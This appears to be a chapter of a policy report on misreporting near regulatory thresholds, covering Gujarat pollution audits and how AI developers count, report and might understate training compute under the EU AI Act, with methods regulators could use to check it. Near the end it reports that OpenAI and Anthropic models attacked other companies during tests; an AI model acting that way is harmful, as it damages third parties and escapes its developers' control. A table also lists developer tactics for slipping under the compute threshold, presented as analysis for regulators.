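- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, chosen at random, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
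- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, and 73 per cent as between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The back-checks found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit. At least 52 of every 93 plants that passed the audit therefore failed the back-check.

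| Result near the end of the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limits in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Some of the plants with readings just under the limit polluted less than reported. The back-checks found more very low particle readings than the auditors did, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

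Audit visits had fixed dates and back-checks were a surprise, so some plants may really have run cleaner on audit days. But temporary clean-ups would not easily explain why so many readings fell in one narrow band, or why the gap nearly closed when the auditors' incentives changed. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

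About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the overall effect shrank to 0.11 and was only weakly significant. They kept the 0.21 figure because other samples from those plants were also very high.

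The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern well. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over 10 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so better audits gave it little reason to clean up.

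The experiment tested all the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but everyone under the new system received it at the same time. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. They also warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

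### Evidence on targeting the threshold itself

The engineers in Gujarat repeated readings at random rather than concentrating on those just under the limit, and the cluster there still shrank. This counts in favour of random checks where false reports are very common. When more than half of the passing reports are wrong, a regulator can find them without targeting those near the limit.

The Danish tax audits were also random, but they give a rough idea of what targeting would have found. The self-employed pile shrank by a quarter after the audits, so targeting it might have been worthwhile. Auditors who looked only at the share-income pile, which barely changed, would mostly have examined lawful dividends.

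Neither the Danish audits nor the Gujarat experiment tested how people respond once they know that auditors are watching a particular range. The Texas study doesn't test this either, because the scores there depend on past violations. Firms in Spain did respond to a known threshold, but it marked the start of closer monitoring for larger firms rather than a range below some other threshold.

A regulator could test this by announcing extra audits below the cutoff in some randomly chosen regions and keeping a uniform rate in the rest. A fall in the number of reports just below the cutoff could mean that liars had complied, cut their emissions or moved to a lower figure, so the regulator would also have to audit a random sample of reports well below that range in both sets of regions the following year.

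## How AI developers count and report training compute

AI developers count their own training compute, much as industrial plants count their own emissions. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

### The rules and their thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission can change this threshold, but it is still 10²⁵ in the Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the act as amended to 27 July 2026. Models above the threshold count as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

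Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Because developers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run begins. A developer whose estimate is below 10²⁵ sends no notice, but should keep checking as training continues.

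The 10²⁵ threshold is a notch, but a softer one than the 25,000-tonne threshold for plants. A provider above 10²⁵ can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must comply while the Commission decides. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ cannot be sure of avoiding the duties.

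The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, concerning security, monitoring and copyright, according to *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

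California and New York use a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

### Two ways to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, describe two methods. A developer can start from the hardware:

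C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the chips actually reached. Or it can start from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on. The 6 arises because each parameter is used in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust that parameter.

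Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose the developer used 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The Commission gives their peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips reached 44 per cent of it, the hardware method gives the same answer:

8,000 × 2,592,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.44 ≈ 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

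The agreement depends on knowing U. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes 50 per cent, which would put this model at 1.03 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main training run on the H800, a similar chip with slower memory and connections. That range would give 3.1 to 7.2 × 10²⁴. A developer with good logs does not have to guess U, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the training dates does.

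The total also depends on which chip speed the developer uses in the calculation. Chips run faster with less precise numbers. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit speed would understate its compute by about a third.

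The formula based on parameters suits only "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of theirs for each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, entering the full 400 billion makes the answer eight times too high.

Developers also often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. The hardware method counts these repeated operations, but the parameter formula does not. The Commission lets developers leave them out.

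The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a provider reports 9.0 × 10²⁴, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. But the estimate must be the provider's best judgement, so a provider that has measured 1.1 × 10²⁵ cannot report 9.0 × 10²⁴ and rely on the margin. The provider must also document its assumptions, and a notice must give the figure to two significant digits and describe the method.

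### What belongs in the total

The invented model's 9.0 × 10²⁴ covers only pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, also recommended counting compute by default and allowing specific exclusions.

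In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that developers count everything they spend on a model's development, except open resources that others made and work done only to reduce risks to society. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to file an itemised account that an auditor could check. Regulators would set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and regularly update the thresholds and accounting standards.

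The table applies both approaches to the invented model, with amounts chosen for illustration.

| Work | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 9.0 | Count | Count |
| Writing 4 trillion tokens of private synthetic data with an older model, and keeping 1 trillion | 0.8 | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning: 2 trillion tokens of attempts at problems | 0.4 | Probably count | Count |
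| Reinforcement learning: updating the model from the best 0.5 trillion | 0.3 | Count | Count |
| Training a separate model that scores the attempts | 0.2 | Leave out | Count |
| Experimental runs the developer abandoned | 6.0 | Leave out | Count |
| Training the older model that wrote the synthetic data | 5.0 | Leave out | Count |
| Safety tests | 0.1 | Leave out | Leave out |
| **Total** | | **10.5** | **21.7** |

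The same model's training compute is just over the EU threshold by one count and more than twice the threshold by the other. Only the pre-training run is below it.

**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating 4 trillion tokens with an older model of the same size takes 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission counts all 4 trillion, including the 3 trillion the developer discarded, because the developer needed them to select the rest. But it exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since nobody could reliably tell it from other public data. If the developer published its synthetic data before training, its total would apparently fall to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Casper and colleagues suggest closing this gap by counting any synthetic data the same developer released openly in,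 say, the previous six months.

**Reinforcement learning.** In this stage the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. The compute used for the adjustments clearly counts. The Commission does not mention the compute used for the attempts, but it probably counts too, because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data. The Commission exempts the compute used to train the scoring model. California's act includes reinforcement learning in the total but does not mention synthetic data.

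**Discarded runs.** The Commission leaves out compute that helped only by teaching the developer's staff something, such as compute used in failed experiments. This is probably the largest exclusion. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's in slightly later periods. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs would make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

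Whether to count a discarded run is sometimes unclear. Suppose a developer trains three full models with different settings and releases the best. The other two taught the staff something, which is a reason to exclude them. But the developer needed all three to choose the best, and the Commission counts discarded synthetic data for the same reason. Casper and colleagues would count all three, though they concede that basic research, which may serve many models at once, would remain a grey area.

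In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", which gives good results with much less compute. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues would, and cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under 6 million dollars. That figure left out the cost of training the teacher, which they identify as DeepSeek-R1. The teacher must have been an earlier version of R1, because DeepSeek built the published one on V3's base model. DeepSeek stated that its figure covered only the official training run. Still, the case shows that a technically correct figure can cover only a small part of a project's cost.

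The Commission's approach has some justification, because a company may use one teacher for ten students, and counting its compute ten times would exaggerate the compute behind each student. If the teacher is itself above 10²⁵ and on the market, its developer has to notify the Commission about it anyway. The approach is weaker for a powerful teacher that never leaves the company. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product, but a developer could dispute whether that describes a teacher.

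When the original developer trains a model further, even after release, the new compute counts toward the model's total. A model could therefore start below the threshold and cross it a year later through updates. When another company modifies the model, that company becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This criterion is indicative, so the European Commission can decide otherwise.

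The two rules don't fit together well. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The Commission counts the compute used to train existing parameters, so the modified model's total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. But the second company added less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider, and the first company's own model is below the 10²⁵ threshold. On a plain reading, neither has to notify anyone.

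### Ways to get under the line

Suppose the developer of the invented model would rather not be covered. The model's total under the Commission's rules is 10.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the developer needs to reduce it by a little over 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Response | What the developer does | Reported total (10²⁴ FLOP) | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train less | Pre-trains on 14 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion | 9.9 | Real |
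| Shift the work | Publishes its synthetic data before training | 9.7 | Avoidance |
| Pick a favourable method | Uses the hardware formula for pre-training and assumes 40 per cent utilisation | 9.7 | Avoidance if it believes the estimate, misreporting if its logs show 44 per cent |
| State a false figure | Leaves out reinforcement learning altogether | 9.8 | Misreporting |

Training on 7 per cent less data would probably make the model only slightly worse, so a developer this close to the threshold can reduce its compute rather than misreport it. A developer that had planned to use 5 × 10²⁵ would have to cut its compute by 80 per cent, and the resulting model might not sell.

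Shifting the work has much more scope, because a developer can move large amounts of it out of the count without weakening the model. It can use a stronger teacher model and a shorter final run. It can also replace machine-written data with data from paid experts, which costs more money but takes almost no compute. Casper and colleagues want a separate cost threshold for this reason. Another option is to let the model do more computation while answering each question. Erben and colleagues point out that such methods have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. If Slemrod's ranking of tax responses carries over, developers will use these options before they train smaller models.

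Even a real cut in compute may do little for safety. A plant that burns less gas emits less carbon dioxide, but a model trained with less compute is not necessarily less capable. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can stay under the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations and still match the capabilities of last year's models that exceeded it. Its report would be accurate, and the European Commission would have to designate the model to bring it under the rules that apply above the threshold.

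An estimate of 40 per cent utilisation is reasonable before training starts, and the developer's logs can later show whether it was right, as fuel records can for a plant. Disagreements over definitions are harder to judge. A developer might honestly conclude that its 0.4 for reinforcement-learning attempts does not count, since the Commission does not mention them. Excluding it here would lower the total only to 10.1, but for a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, the exclusion could determine whether the total crosses the threshold.

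### When compute falls for other reasons

Training compute can fall for reasons unrelated to regulatory thresholds. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's figures, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out about six months earlier. According to Epoch, OpenAI was short of time and chips, and had found that it could improve its models faster by applying more reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by doing a larger pre-training run. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the comparison relies on outside estimates.

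Legal cutoffs are a poor explanation for this drop. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before California's legislature passed SB 53. Its training compute was also very probably still above 10²⁵ FLOP, so using less would not have freed OpenAI from its EU duties.

If GPT-4.5 had taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5 had taken 9 × 10²⁴, the same engineering decision would have looked like an attempt to get under the EU threshold. A researcher who suspects this should check whether compute fell by a similar proportion at developers far above any cutoff, and whether the suspected developer moved to smaller models with more reinforcement learning. Neither check would be conclusive, since a developer could make the change both for engineering reasons and to get under a threshold.

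## Checking the training compute that developers report

The tests of reported income and pollution needed either many reports on both sides of a threshold or a second record that the reporting party did not control. There are too few AI models to provide that many reports. Only partial second records of training compute exist, held mostly by cloud companies, electricity suppliers and the developers' own staff.

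| Test | Earlier use | Prospects for training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Counting reports on each side of the cutoff | Chinese air-quality readings | Poor, because there are too few models |
| Watching a cluster when the cutoff moves | Pakistan's minimum tax | Weak, because compute is growing fast anyway |
| Comparing reports with a third party's records | Danish wages | Useful if an independent company rents out the chips |
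| Replacing reports with automatic readings | Chinese air monitors | Promising, but much of the technology does not exist yet |
| Auditing reports directly | Danish income tax | Good, if auditors can see the logs |

### Too few models for a histogram

Suppose we would expect five models just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if there were no rule, and nine turn up. That is the same 80 per cent excess as in the invented industry, where 180 plants reported in a bin that should have held 100. If models arrive independently of one another, the chance of seeing at least n of them follows from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for small counts:

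P(at least n) = 1 − e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 5²/2! + … + 5ⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!)

| Models in the window | Chance of at least this many when five are expected |
|---|---|
| 7 | 24% |
| 8 | 13% |
| 9 | 7% |
| 10 | 3% |

If five models are expected, nine or more would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time. A researcher who uses the customary 5 per cent standard would therefore need at least ten. Even if developers did bunch, and raised the average from five to nine, the count would reach ten only about 41 per cent of the time. With 100 plants expected, by contrast, an excess of 80 is about eight times the usual chance variation.

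Five is a realistic number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that developers will have released about 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and about 81 above 10²⁶. That leaves about 84 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. They also found that each tenfold range of model size receives about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, which implies that each range contains about the same number of models. The band from 8 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ would then hold about eight models, released over many years.

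The Commission also lacks the part of the histogram below the threshold, because developers there send no notice, just as most American plants that emit under 25,000 tonnes file no emissions report. The AI Act gives the Commission a way to fill this gap. Erben and colleagues point out that providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents stating the compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy use, and must hand them over on request, even if the model is below the threshold.

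Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that developers of some open models can be exempt from some documentation duties, but lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The threshold may therefore also determine whether they have to document their compute at all.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. Such a change would offer another test, because a cluster that the old threshold had caused should then disappear. But the compute of leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so developers would soon exceed 10²⁵ anyway.

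### How close the outside estimates come

Researchers could instead build a histogram from their own estimates. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it thinks took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the newest from about spring 2025. It grades each estimate by how precise it is.

| Epoch's grade | Models | With a numerical estimate | Estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ or less |
|---|---|---|---|
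| High precision | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Low precision | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Speculative | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 25 | 12 |

The last column uses a factor of 2.2, the average error Epoch found when it used benchmark scores (results on standard tests of a model's abilities) to estimate compute that was already known. An error of that size could put any of the 12 models at or below the threshold. Epoch had better information for many of them, such as parameter counts and dataset sizes, so the four high-precision estimates are probably much more accurate. But six of the 12 estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, and an error of 30 per cent, the margin the Commission allows developers, would be enough to put those models below the threshold.

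One of the six, Inflection-2.5, is on the threshold because of a judgement by Epoch. Its developer said it used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch raised the figure to 10²⁵ because the model outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, which had used 10²⁵.

Estimation errors can also put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. When Epoch tested its method, it used benchmark scores to estimate that Qwen-2.5 72B had taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. It estimated 2.0 × 10²⁵ for a Llama 3 model that had taken 6.3 × 10²⁴. Both errors are larger than the typical error of 50 per cent that was enough to hide a pile almost completely in the simulated French companies.

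Epoch lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. It grouped them because their compute is uncertain, so the list is not evidence that they cluster near the threshold. For some, Epoch had too little information to make any estimate.

Neither Epoch's list nor Kumar and Manning's forecast shows whether developers bunch below the threshold. Epoch compiled its list to count models above the threshold, not to find a cluster below it. The listed models came out before the duties began in August 2025, but developers already knew about the threshold by then, so some could have reacted early. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to models from 2017 to 2023. They acknowledge that the rules might make companies less willing to release covered models, in which case the forecast would be too high.

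Missing data make reported compute harder to check. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023 had a compute figure, and unannounced models are missing from the data entirely. A developer could hide how close it was to the threshold by publishing nothing.

### Comparing a developer's figures with each other

A regulator can ask a developer for several figures that should agree. Erben and colleagues recommend that the Commission require two estimates of each model's training compute, one based on the hardware and one based on the parameters. They would count it as evidence of non-compliance if the estimates differed by more than a factor of ten or conflicted with other information about the training.

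That limit is far too wide to catch a modest lie, and the honest range is also wide, because two honest methods can differ by up to a factor of two. Suppose a developer reports 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, and the regulator has a second estimate that happens to be exactly right:

| True compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Reported (10²⁴ FLOP) | True figure divided by reported figure | How the gap would look |
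|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.5 | 1.3 | Normal |
| 19 | 9.5 | 2.0 | Possible between two honest methods |
| 50 | 9.5 | 5.3 | Suspicious, but under the tenfold limit |
| 100 | 9.5 | 10.5 | Evidence of non-compliance |

Of the 25 models that Epoch gives a number for, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 are above 10²⁶. If developers had reported a figure just under 10²⁵ for all 25, the tenfold limit would have caught only those two. There is no suggestion that any developer did so.

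A developer that used 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to cut its compute almost in half to get under the threshold, but it could instead report half the true figure and still be within the range of honest disagreement about compute estimates. The check is therefore weakest where getting under the threshold starts to require large cuts in compute.

A developer that lies carefully would make both estimates agree, since it supplies the inputs to both. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing figures would not detect fraudulent reporting, and that a direct check would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. The comparison is better at catching mistakes and careless lies. Asking for the inputs, such as the number of chips, the days of training and the number of tokens, makes lying harder because each one has to be consistent with invoices, technical papers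 and what staff remember.

Complete logs would be better evidence, but they are unwieldy. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half-hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider accepting cluster-wide averages. An average is easier to falsify than the records behind it. An auditor could limit this risk by asking for the full logs from a few randomly chosen hours.

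### Electricity and test scores

The regulator could also work out compute from the electricity a training run used. The invented model from the last section trained on 8,000 chips for 30 days. Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The run then uses

8,000 × 1.4 × 720 hours ≈ 8.1 million kilowatt-hours

Working backwards, the regulator divides the electricity used by 1.4 kilowatts per chip to get 5.76 million chip-hours. At the same chip speed and 44 per cent utilisation as before, that gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the developer's figure. But if the regulator knows only that each chip draws between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, the estimate could be anywhere from 7.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which spans the threshold. The estimate also depends on the developer's figure for utilisation.

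Electricity data are most useful when they come from the supplier, which has no stake in the compute figure. A gas company could check a plant's fuel records in the same way. However, a supplier's meter usually covers a whole data centre, which may be running other work on the same days. Erben and colleagues note that the data would have to be detailed enough to isolate the training run.

They also suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This takes little effort and needs no confidential data, but a strong result may only mean that the developer found a more efficient method or trained the model to imitate a stronger one. Epoch does not use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because these models do extra computation while answering. The check is therefore least reliable for reasoning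 models, which have become common.

### Records from cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud company, which keeps billing records. These records are the closest equivalent to an employer's wage report. They show how many chips a customer had, for how long, and how the chips were connected. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks was probably training a large model.

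The records mostly give an upper limit on training compute. Suppose the invented developer rented its 8,000 chips for 90 days but trained the model for only 30 of them and spent the rest on experiments, which the Commission does not count. At 44 per cent utilisation, the chips could have performed 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in the 90 days, so the bill alone would suggest a model well over the threshold. The limit is much more informative when it is low, because a developer that rented too few chips to reach 10²⁵ operations, and had no others, must be telling the truth when it reports a model below the threshold. Technical data such as the traffic between chips would narrow the range.

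Erben and colleagues describe several limits to this method:

- A developer can split its training between cloud companies, so that no single one sees the whole run.
- The cloud company may be closely tied to the developer, or even part of the same company, and then its records are not independent.
- About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need new legal powers abroad or help from other governments.
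- Cloud companies may refuse to share confidential information about their customers.

They suggest starting with a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud company for records that support the compute figure they report. Honest developers below the threshold would have a reason to take part, so the Commission might learn something from a refusal. But a developer might also refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

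### Training runs that nobody reports

A developer could also train a large model without telling the regulator, which would leave no figures to compare. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could be required to identify their largest customers, as banks are under money-laundering laws, and that regulators could keep a map of large computing clusters and their owners.

A map of clusters would leave out many that could cross the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if it used the size limit from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. That order required companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips. At 44 per cent utilisation, about 2,700 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

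Employees can reveal both false reports and unreported runs. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, now has an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others who work with model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). They can also answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. A large training run involves many people, so a lie about it should be as hard to sustain as one at a large employer. A small team with private logs would be harder to catch. The AI Office also takes complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model, but they seldom know how much compute the model took.

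### Checking between states

Checking would be harder if governments agreed to limit AI development and suspected each other of cheating. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors would have to check that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that the state has no undeclared computing in either known or hidden data centres.

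If inspectors know how many chips a data centre has and how much power they use, they can estimate the total computing it did. The work the developer declares should account for that total. A developer that left out part of a training run would have to explain what the chips were doing then, whereas a regulator that looks only at one reported figure has no reason to ask. Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared run to see whether they get the same result.

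Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features built into the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. A state would have to defeat all of them to cheat safely. Governments could use the last three fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that puts pressure on its staff. The first three still have unsolved technical problems, and Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around them until there is substantial progress.

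The European Commission's task is easier in one respect, because companies face fines and depend on the European market. But Baker and colleagues assume that states have agreed to inspections, while the Commission mostly has to work from documents that developers send it. Baker and colleagues' methods are also meant for thousands of chips running for months, so they would cover most training runs near 10²⁵ FLOP but could miss a developer that spread its work across many small sites.

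### What the Commission has done so far

In August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand technical documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). A fine can reach 15 million euros even if that exceeds 3 per cent of a company's turnover, so a company with a turnover of 100 million euros could be fined 15 per cent of it. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

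The Commission's most useful power for checking compute is the power to demand documents. According to Mondaq, each request must warn the provider that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a developer that repeats a false compute figure in its reply risks a further fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. An evaluation measures a model's capabilities rather than its training compute, but that may be enough, since the Commission can designate a capable model that is below the threshold.

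Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. One set of requests asked about security, monitoring and outside evaluations of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It asked for those summaries and for details of how the companies comply with copyright law.

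Mondaq's list of topics does not include training compute. But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of models above the threshold received extra questions about their additional duties. A provider that had wrongly placed itself below the threshold would presumably not have received those questions.

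In October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step that can come before a formal investigation. They do not mean that any company broke the law.

The Commission has since focused on safety incidents. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their models attacked other companies during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats these incidents as the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules.

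News searches on 4 December 2026 found no report of a formal proceeding, a fine, a finding or an audit of anyone's training compute under the AI Act. The AI Office may have checked some figures privately, and it had held its powers for only four months.
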